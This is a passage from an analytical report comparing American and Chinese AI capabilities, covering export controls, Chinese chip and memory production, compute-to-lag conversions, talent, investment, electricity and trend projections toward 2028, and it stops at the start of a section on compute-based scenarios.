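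Anthropic writes that the United States will have "roughly 11 times more compute" than China's AI sector if it tightens its restrictions. Anthropic attributes the figure to "one study", which it does not name in the text. People often repeat the number without the condition. The first row of the table, with no smuggled or rented chips, gives about the same ratio, so the figure is plausible if enforcement works. It is about twice the present ratio, and reaching it would take time because better enforcement would not remove chips that smugglers have already delivered.

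### What limits Chinese production

Chinese-made chips are the only channel that Washington cannot close by restricting access to finished American chips. Three things hold production back.

The first is lithography. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slow and expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million with the process for Nvidia's new Rubin generation. In an analysis updated in September 2026, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

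Yield, the share of chips that work, is the second limit. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC's yield was below 50 per cent on a process where TSMC achieved 90. Larger chips suffer more, because each is more likely to contain a flaw:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In Somala's example, a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70 per cent. An 800 mm² AI chip with the same density of defects would have a yield of only 12 per cent. The formula may also explain why Huawei made its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of silicon of about 400 mm² each, whereas the 910C used two of about 665 mm². At that defect density, the smaller size raises the yield per piece from 18 to 35 per cent but leaves less room for transistors on each piece.

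The tightest limit now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, and Somala expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, Somala estimates that 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 will use HBM made in China. The processors themselves are less scarce. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that all of that capacity could produce tens of millions of Ascend processors a year.

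Memory should matter less by 2028. Somala splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, the factors are 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100 times. China's memory supply catches up considerably in this projection, but Nvidia's chips also improve, so the gap only halves.

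### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates Huawei's and Nvidia's aggregate compute by multiplying each company's expected output by the speeds on its published product roadmap. In the paper's high case for Huawei, the company makes 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. In the median case, the shares are under 3 per cent and 1 per cent. Anthropic repeats the high-case percentages as a plain forecast.

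| Estimate | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, 2026, median | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, 2026, high | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4%, at most 6% |
| McGuire, 2027, median | 2 million | 10.1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, 2027, high | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

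McGuire openly argues for export controls, but he labelled his assumptions, and Epoch AI reached a similar share for 2026 by a different method. Somala modelled each source of memory separately and got 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, he expects it to make about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

The record for 2025 suggests treating low estimates with some caution. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000 from Huawei alone, twice the highest target given by sources close to the company. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000. Part of that output relied on foreign processors and memory that will not be available again, but analysts who assumed the controls were working as designed underestimated production by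 a factor of four.

Even if the 2026 estimate for Huawei is too low by a factor of four, its output would be about 15 per cent of Nvidia's. The comparison also leaves out other chip designers, and including them would probably widen the US lead. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

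Chips last for years, so low output changes the national totals only gradually, but Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds the world total at the end of 2025. If 72 per cent of that output goes to American sites, the United States will have about 31 million H100e by the end of 2026, even without Google's new chips. Huawei's production would bring the compute inside China to about 2.7 million H100e. Imports, smuggling and other Chinese designers will add an unknown amount.

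### Where Chinese chips are catching up

Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, found that Chinese chips had gained on Western ones by several measures. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese chip in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's speed at about a third of the price. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, had grown by 24 per cent a year on Chinese chips and 13 per cent on others.

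They thought that Chinese chips could match Western ones in bandwidth with the next generation. At the growth rates they gave, however, closing the gap of two and a half times would take about ten years. The next generation did narrow the gap, with 4 terabytes a second on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 8 on Nvidia's B300, but Nvidia's Rubin reaches 22.

The gap in speed has also widened since. At the low precision developers now often use to run models, Somala puts the B300 at almost seven times the speed of the Ascend 950, and expects Nvidia's lead to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei remains more competitive on bandwidth per dollar, where the 950DT matches the B300 if it costs around $20,000, as Somala assumes. Huawei also links far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though the links between distant chips may become congested.

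Software is another obstacle. Somala reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the food-delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, software is becoming less of a barrier, and more Chinese-made chips will count towards frontier training.

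Some analysts expect much faster growth. Bernstein Research, as Forkast reports, projects that the domestic share of China's AI chip supply will rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, and that production capacity will exceed demand in 2028. Both projections could come true while the United States keeps a large lead. The domestic share rises when imports fall, even if output stays the same, and ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese-made chips already provide half of the compute inside the country. Demand depends on what Chinese customers want and can pay for, which may be much less than American companies are buying.

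Futurum's *Escape Velocity* challenges Epoch AI's projection more directly, on memory. It places China one generation behind in HBM, with a chance to catch up in 2028, while Somala places it two generations behind. Newer memory will help Huawei's chips, but the projection depends mainly on the volume of memory. Somala tested an optimistic case in which China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what he expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

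### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

American policy has changed several times. In April 2025 Washington began to require licences for the H20, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then limited imports. On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power.

McGuire warned that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so a shipment of that size would have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total for China. Those chips do not seem to have arrived. In April 2026 ChinaTalk described the orders as unconfirmed and in regulatory limbo. In May Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, and Tom's Hardware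 reports that he put Nvidia's share of it at zero. Forecasters can therefore infer little from an approval until customs data or company accounts show deliveries.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says instead that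 the data-centre requirement starts after 90 days, which would be in mid-February 2027.

ChinaTalk's central estimate is that rented chips provide 36 per cent of the compute Chinese companies use. If those companies lost all of these chips, the American advantage would rise from about fivefold to eightfold. The actual effect depends on how many licences Washington grants, what officials regard as significant, and whether Chinese customers can conceal their identity by renting through other companies.

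The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. A lag grows steadily between releases, so its average is the lag at release plus half the interval. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. The national lag would grow by less if other Chinese laboratories released models in between. Moonshot has an interest either in appearing to be a victim of the rule or in reassuring investors, and it is hard to tell which applies because the sources are anonymous.

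### Converting a compute deficit into months

If the compute behind the best models grows by a constant factor each year, a deficit corresponds to a delay:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a country with one-fifth of the leader's compute is 13 months behind, and a country with one-eleventh is 19 months behind. This calculation assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best model and use it equally well.

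The growth rate needs checking because the same compute deficit means a longer lag when growth is slower. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). That supports a rate of 4.5, but the largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. More recent figures for related quantities are lower. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the compute of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November it found that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

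| Yearly growth | What has grown at this rate | Fivefold deficit | Elevenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Compute of new chips worldwide | 21 months | 31 months |
| 3 | OpenAI's spending on compute | 18 months | 26 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's spending on compute | 14 months | 21 months |
| 4.5 | Assumption in the example above | 13 months | 19 months |
| 5 | Frontier training compute since 2020 | 12 months | 18 months |

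Compute grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more compute every year. Laboratories can also increase training compute faster than the supply of chips grows, by using a larger share of the world's chips or training for longer, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI concludes that chip production would have to accelerate for the present scaling to continue. A forecast for 2028 should therefore allow for training compute growing less than 4.5-fold a year. With slower growth, China's compute deficit would equal a lag of more months than the usual conversion suggests.

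### Why measured lags are shorter

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 2.4-fold compute deficit, about half the lowest ratio above. Some of the difference comes from how the lag is measured. If the true lag is eight to ten months, as CAISI and the tests on private benchmarks suggest, the deficit is 2.7- to 3.5-fold.

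The most persuasive explanation for the rest is that Chinese laboratories learn from published work and from each other's open models. Training methods also improve, which the simple conversion leaves out. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and both countries adopt them at the same time, the growth factor in the formula becomes 4.5 × 3, or 13.5. A fivefold compute deficit then equals a lag of about seven months, and an elevenfold deficit equals about 11 months.

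That estimate fits the measured lag well, but it depends on an assumed rate of improvement in methods. If methods only halve the compute needed each year, the fivefold deficit equals about 2.3 years. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls at least ninefold a year. This shows that efficiency improves fast, but the figure includes the effect of cheaper chips and covers running models, not training them. Nobody has measured how soon Chinese laboratories adopt American methods. Anthropic argues that more compute leads to better methods, which is a reason to expect the leader to find more of them, but copying a method that works takes far fewer experiments than finding one. Anthropic's argument becomes stronger if American laboratories keep more of their methods secret.

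Chinese laboratories might also use compute more efficiently than American ones at any given time. Scarce compute gives them a reason to, and DeepSeek's low prices are consistent with greater efficiency. But the evidence is mixed, because Kimi K3 may be nearly twice the size of some American models that it outscored.

China could also gain by concentrating its compute in one project, since most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100e, less than ChinaTalk's total for China, so a single Chinese project could in principle match it. But Blablová and Rahman describe China's chips as scattered across dozens of developers, and the largest sites are modest. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's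 *Huawei Horinger* projects only 141,000 for early 2028. Concentration therefore shows what China could do more than it explains why the lag is short now.

Distillation also saves compute, though nobody can say how many months of the difference it accounts for. A laboratory still needs chips to train on the answers it collects, so tighter chip controls would weaken distillation too, as Anthropic points out.

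The last possible reason is that new chips take time to affect the models that laboratories release. Laboratories trained the models of 2026 partly on chips obtained in 2024 and 2025, when China still had its stockpile of foreign memory and faced few limits on renting compute. If compute matters as much as Anthropic and McGuire believe, the wider gap in 2026 should affect models released in 2027 and 2028. China's lag fell during the first eight months of 2026, even though American companies were already adding chips much faster, which is some evidence against a close link between compute and lag over periods of less than a year.

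## Talent, research, investment and electricity as indicators

Compute only loosely predicts how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, so analysts also look at researchers, papers, investment and electricity supply. Data on these is often easier to find than data on chips, but none of it directly measures how good a country's best model is.

### Talent

Most studies of AI talent sample authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted 5,823 papers in 2025. Analysts look up where each author works now and where each took a first degree, which is a rough guide to national origin. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives figures for 2019 from a sample of 675 authors.

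| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 69% |

These numbers can vary by several points depending on the sample. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share at 42 per cent rather than 46. For 2025, City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a count by The Economist in which half of the researchers began their careers in China, compared with Carnegie's 57 per cent. The change since 2019 is much larger than either discrepancy.

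China has gained mainly by training more researchers and keeping more of them. The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses, with 30 Chinese-trained authors working in the United States for every American-trained author in China. Those who move also tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one six years later. Ten had gone to China. These counts don't reflect differences in influence between researchers, and one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

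Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, studied the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Depending on the careers of the other 85, the share of all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent. At least 80 had spent time at an American institution, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates the case when it describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China".

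Johnston and Zegart also found that 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. They started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would naturally be in China, so this does not necessarily contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of ten in 100. That figure is the better guide to how many Chinese researchers leave the United States.

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says the United States has the most AI researchers "of any country by far". The underlying data set excludes China, so it cannot show which of the two countries has more.

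Talent is easier to project than chips or policy because most of the people who will build AI models in 2028 already work in the field. China is unlikely to run short of capable researchers by then. But conference authors don't fully represent the people who build frontier models, because companies can stop publishing without losing staff. Google ranked first among institutions in Carnegie's ranking for 2022 and Peking University ranked first in 2025, a change that may partly reflect greater secrecy at American companies.

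### Papers and patents

Stanford HAI counts English-language AI publications and credits a paper once to each country where an author works. By this count, China produced 17.8 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3 per cent. China received 20.6 per cent of citations and the United States 12.6 per cent. The database had no country for 39 per cent of the papers, so these shares are rough estimates.

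The two countries are closer in highly cited papers, which forecasters were already using in 2019 to predict when China would overtake the United States. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If at least six of those had no co-author in mainland China, counting Hong Kong as part of China would put China ahead.

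China accounted for 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12 per cent, but American patents have had more influence, receiving 52 per cent of all citations from later patents compared with 30 per cent for Chinese ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference in quality because the citation figures go back to 2010. The American share of new patents was much higher in the earlier years, peaking at 43 per cent in 2015, and older patents have had longer to collect citations.

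Comparing counts of notable models across editions of Stanford HAI's report can give a misleading trend. Epoch AI selects these models by hand, and its database lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China for 2025. Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region that year, so its current count for China in 2024 must be above 30. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15, but that figure comes from the previous edition, and Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database.

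All these counts measure past activity. The latest figures for papers and patents are from 2024, four years before the 2028 forecast date. Patent counts also give a method for allocating server capacity the same weight as a better way to train models.

### Investment

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. This 23-fold American advantage is the most widely quoted investment figure. It covers deals such as venture capital and private equity in companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Other periods and definitions give very different ratios.

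| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $164 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2024 (calculated from growth rates) | $110 billion | $9.4 billion | 12 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2013–2025 | $757 billion | $132 billion | 6 |
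| Spending on AI data centres and equipment, 2026 | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |

A few large deals can dominate a single year's investment total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 was more than three times the Chinese total for that year.

Private investment figures also leave out China's government guidance funds, which officials set up to earn a return while serving industrial policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, though commentators sometimes compare the full total with private investment in 2025 alone. Stanford HAI also reports $1.7 billion a year in US government contracts and grants. Including both annual amounts lowers the ratio of US to Chinese investment from 23 to about 14. The ratio would be lower still if most of the Chinese money came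 in recent years. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, guidance funds have 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital, but that covers every industry and includes money they have yet to spend.

The larger omission is what established companies spend from their own revenue. Alibaba, for example, can train Qwen without raising venture capital. Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright's *Examining China's AI Financing* (Rhodium Group, September 2026) estimates that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. The Chinese figure comes from a survey of 13 companies, so it may miss some smaller ones.

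This spending is the most useful financial indicator for 2028, because the data centres that companies pay for in 2026 and 2027 will train and run the models of 2028. Tian and Wright expect the Chinese total to reach $193 billion in 2027, but they report that Tencent's spending fell in 2025 because it could not get enough chips. Low investment is therefore partly a result of the chip shortage, so a forecaster who lists the two as separate Chinese weaknesses counts the same problem twice.

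A shortage of money could also hold back Chinese AI companies. ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu turned negative in the first half of 2026, and that revenue from AI laboratories covers less than 8 per cent of the year's spending. Wright expects finance to matter more than chip controls in the long run. American companies also spend far more than they earn from AI, but they borrow heavily on the bond market, which Chinese AI companies have hardly used. Tian and Wright expect state money to go mainly to chips, so it is unlikely to fill the gap for model developers.

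### Electricity

Data-centre capacity is the amount of power a country's data centres can draw, measured in gigawatts (GW). Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put American capacity at 56 GW by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at more than 24 GW. They built their estimate from individual buildings because published figures for China differ by a factor of 15. Both totals include data centres that do ordinary computing.

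China has more room than the United States to increase its electricity use. The Next Web reports that China's reserve margin, the generating capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80 per cent, while the American grid is under strain. Claims that cheap and plentiful electricity will let China catch up are based on this difference.

Electricity is useful for AI only if there are chips to run on it:

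running compute = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

Stanford HAI's worldwide totals of 29.6 GW for AI data centres and 17.1 million H100-equivalents imply about 1.7 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents likely to be in China by the end of 2026 would need less than 5 GW. Even if Chinese chips use twice as much electricity for the same work, the total would be about 9 GW. China would need many more chips before building more power stations increased the amount of compute it could run. Plentiful electricity does help to a lesser extent, by making less efficient chips affordable to run.

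American companies will probably run short of power before Chinese companies do. If 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, those chips would need up to 29 GW, equal to about half of all American data-centre capacity, though newer chips use less power for the same work. If power shortages leave many of these chips idle, the American lead in computing power in use will be smaller than its lead in chips. For a 2028 forecast, delays in connecting American data centres to the grid therefore matter more than China's total generating capacity.

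### Composite indexes

A composite index combines several indicators into one score. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, scored the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4. They first converted each indicator to a common scale using fixed low and high reference values, which they call anchors:

s = 100 × (x − low) / (high − low)

Here x is a country's result. They then multiplied each score by a weight and added up the weighted scores. Dividing the published points by the weights gives back the scores out of 100.

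| Dimension | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 56.5 | 51.5 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 74.0 | 56.0 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 86.0 | 66.5 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| AI for science | 10% | 71.5 | 69.1 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| Social impact | 10% | 41.0 | 70.0 |

Li and Yin set the weights partly by expert judgement, and other weights are just as easy to defend. The next table applies four alternative sets of weights to the same scores. Where the weight of one dimension changes, the other weights stay in the same proportion to each other.

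| Weights | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.1 | 59.4 | United States by 9 |
| All seven equal | 68.3 | 60.6 | United States by 8 |
| Policy and governance removed | 65.9 | 60.1 | United States by 6 |
| Technical performance raised to 50% | 75.5 | 62.3 | United States by 13 |
| Social impact raised to 40% | 59.1 | 62.9 | China by 4 |

China moves ahead if social impact (the use and acceptance of AI in daily life) is given a weight of more than about 31 per cent. That weight would be reasonable for a forecast about adoption but strange for one about frontier models. Policy and governance has only a tenth of the weight but accounts for about two-fifths of the published American lead, although a mature set of AI laws does not obviously produce better models.

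The scores also depend on the choice of anchors. Li and Yin cite a 12-fold American advantage in private investment, yet the dimension that includes it scores 74 for the United States and 56 for China. Many of the indicators measure volume, which may be why China as a whole scores 59.4 while its strongest region, around Shanghai, scores only 40.0. Because a single laboratory builds the best model, national volume is a weak indicator of how good that model is.

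Recorded Future compares the two countries on five pillars, one of which combines models and compute, and its summary gives no numerical weights. It concluded that China has no clear lead on any pillar. If that is right, no choice of weights could put China clearly ahead, so the overall conclusion depends entirely on the judgement about each pillar. Recorded Future thought the talent pool probably still favoured the United States, but Carnegie's later count of where researchers work favours China. If China does lead on talent, the overall result also depends on how much weight each pillar gets.

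### How well the indicators have tracked the gap

Private investment has been a poor guide to how far Chinese models trail American ones. American investment was 12 times China's in 2024 and 23 times in 2025, but the average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed at about seven months. Investment doesn't track model output in other countries either. South Korea produced five notable models in 2025 with $1.8 billion of private investment, while Britain produced one with $5.9 billion. Some of the money raised in 2025 will affect only later models, so a wider capability gap in 2027 would partly support using investment as an indicator. Infrastructure spending is a better guide to compute, since the American lead is sixfold in spending and fivefold in chips, but it doesn't predict the lag in months any better.

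Paper counts are an even worse indicator of model quality. China already leads the United States in papers but not in models. Europe also published more papers than the United States in 2024 and received more citations, yet it produced only two notable models in 2025. The main reason is probably that different people write the papers and build the models. Companies made 92 per cent of notable models in 2025 but wrote only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. Counts of highly cited papers have at least moved in the same direction as the model gap since 2023, but so have many other things that grew in China over that period.

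The evidence on talent is harder to interpret. China's share of NeurIPS authors rose from 27 to 41 per cent between 2022 and 2025 without a lasting fall in China's average lag behind the United States. Additional talent may matter little, or China might have fallen further behind without it. Neither the Carnegie nor the Hoover study relates its counts to model scores, so neither can distinguish between these explanations.

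### Whether talent can make up for scarce compute

Zegart and Johnston see DeepSeek's success as a warning that the United States is losing its advantage in talent. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of their first study, export controls may slow China's progress but will not stop it. The reasoning is that good researchers find methods that need less compute, so a country with enough of them can match a rival that has more chips.

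One problem with this argument is that it requires a large lead in methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as assumed earlier when converting compute into months, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute needs methods about a year and a half ahead to match it. Chinese laboratories would also have to keep those methods to themselves, but they publish much of what they discover.

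The main reply to the talent argument is Anthropic's point that laboratories need compute for the experiments that produce better methods. A simple formula from economics shows what is at stake:

research progress = (researchers)^a × (compute)^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers matter relative to compute. China has about 1.2 times as many leading researchers as the United States, according to Carnegie's figures, and its companies have about a fifth as much compute as American companies. If a is 0.5, Chinese research advances at about half the American rate. The two rates are equal only if a is about 0.9, which would mean that compute hardly matters. The researcher figures are approximate because they use conference authors as a rough stand-in for laboratory staff. China can also stay closer than the formula implies because copying is easier than discovery,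 although copying does not help a country take the lead.

Developers' own accounts mostly support the view that talent does not fully make up for shortages of money and chips. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes the founder of DeepSeek, the usual example of talent overcoming scarcity, as saying "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models". *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model amid new limits on renting chips abroad. The Reuters report came within about ten days of the limits taking effect, so some of the delay may have other causes.

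The rental rule could provide a better test during 2027, because it reduces Chinese laboratories' compute but leaves their staff in place. If the laboratories keep to their usual release intervals and the lag stays near seven months, the case for talent as an indicator will be stronger. If releases slow and the lag grows, that would support the view that compute limits them more than talent does, provided that the US government enforces the rule and American companies do not speed up for other reasons.

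## Projecting the gap forward to 2028

Forecasters project the present gap forward by extending a trend, building a scenario from inputs such as compute, or collecting people's judgements. Their forecasts for parity range from the end of 2026 to never, mainly because small differences in the assumptions compound over two years.

### Where two trend lines cross

The simplest method is to draw a straight line through each country's past scores and find where the lines meet:

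years until crossing = gap ÷ (follower's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain)

In these projections, China catches up only if its best models improve faster than the best American ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best American model led the best Chinese one by 8.6 points in December 2025 and by 5.2 points after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Epoch AI finds that the American frontier gains 14 points a year, and the catch-up dates below are based on that rate.

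| Chinese gain (points a year) | Crossing date, from the December 2025 gap | Crossing date, from the July 2026 gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Never | Never |
| 15 | Mid-2034 | Autumn 2031 |
| 16 | Spring 2030 | Early 2029 |
| 18 | Early 2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| 20 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 |

Chinese models would have to gain just over 16 points a year from July 2026 to match US models by the end of 2028. The forecast therefore depends on a difference of about two points a year, and nobody can measure the rates of gain that precisely. Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had gained 15.5 points a year since April 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 13 to 18.

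The Chinese slope is even harder to estimate, because it changes with the starting date. The next table shows linear fits to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores for the Chinese models that set national records. The crossing dates assume the July gap and an American gain of 14 points a year.

| Chinese record-setting models included | Gain (points a year) | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to July 2026 | 13 | Never |
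| January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) to July 2026 | 11 | Never |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | 17 | Spring 2028 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 (without Kimi K3) | 14 | Never |

The trend lines cross for only one of these periods, and only because of a single model. That row has a second problem, which is that it compares China's recent slope with an older American one. The American frontier also gained about 17 points a year from December 2025 to June 2026, so lines fitted to the same months for both countries barely converge.

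The method would have produced a badly wrong forecast in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. On Epoch AI's current scores, the Chinese record had risen by 11 points in four months, a rate of 32 points a year, while the American record had been rising at 23 a year. The gap was three points, so the method would have predicted parity in May 2025, but at the end of that month the gap was five points.

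Epoch AI extends its trend only to 1 January 2027. It expects a model that sets a new record then to score about 170, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 166 to 176. That interval is about twice as wide as the gap between the two countries in July 2026, and a forecast for the end of 2028 would extend two years further.

### Two projections from July 2026

Shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, scaling01 projected the gap on two indexes. The Chinese trend was 2.9 months behind the American one on the Artificial Analysis index and was projected to cross it in late 2027. On the ECI, the Chinese trend was 6.1 months behind, and the projection showed it never crossing the American one.

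The article's closing notes put the first crossing in early 2027 instead of late 2027. The earlier date is close to the article's separate projection that Moonshot alone will pass Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027. A trend line for one laboratory is a weaker basis for a forecast than a trend line for the country, because anyone who picks the fastest-improving laboratory after seeing the results is partly picking the one that has been lucky. scaling01 lists this selection bias among the possible explanations for China's rapid gains.

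Projections based on the ECI also depend on which laboratories are compared. scaling01 estimated that Zhipu was gaining 16 points a year, OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each, and Anthropic 25, or 18 without its unreleased Mythos Preview. At those rates, Zhipu would eventually catch OpenAI but fall further behind Anthropic.

The Artificial Analysis projection is hard to check because the index's tests have since changed, but the 28 per cent gap in early December counts against the forecast of parity within a year.

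In the ECI projection, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 points by 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The 90 per cent band runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 a score almost two points higher than the preliminary figure used in this projection, so the central date should probably be earlier. If no Chinese model has reached 161 by the summer of 2027, Chinese progress will have slowed, and parity by 2028 will be much less likely.

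### Extending a percentage gap

According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported by China Daily, the American lead fell from 9 per cent in May to about 3 per cent in September, or 1.5 points a month. If the lead kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero in November 2026, and Chinese models would be more than 35 per cent ahead by the end of 2028.

The result also depends on the curve used. The gap shrank by two-thirds between May and September. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every four months, it would be 1 per cent in January 2027 and would never reach zero. A forecaster who counts a gap within measurement error as parity would then say China had caught up, while one who requires a Chinese lead would say it never would.

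After new American releases in October and November, the American lead on Arena's text ranking was three times as large as in August. This shows why Bloomberg Intelligence's straight-line projection was unsafe, although it does not directly refute the projection, which uses LiveBench.

Robert Lea, the analyst responsible for the series, gave no date for parity. According to 观察者网, he wrote that China's progress cast further doubt on whether the United States could keep its technological lead in the long term. His figures support that claim much better than they support a forecast of parity within weeks.

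### A scenario built from compute

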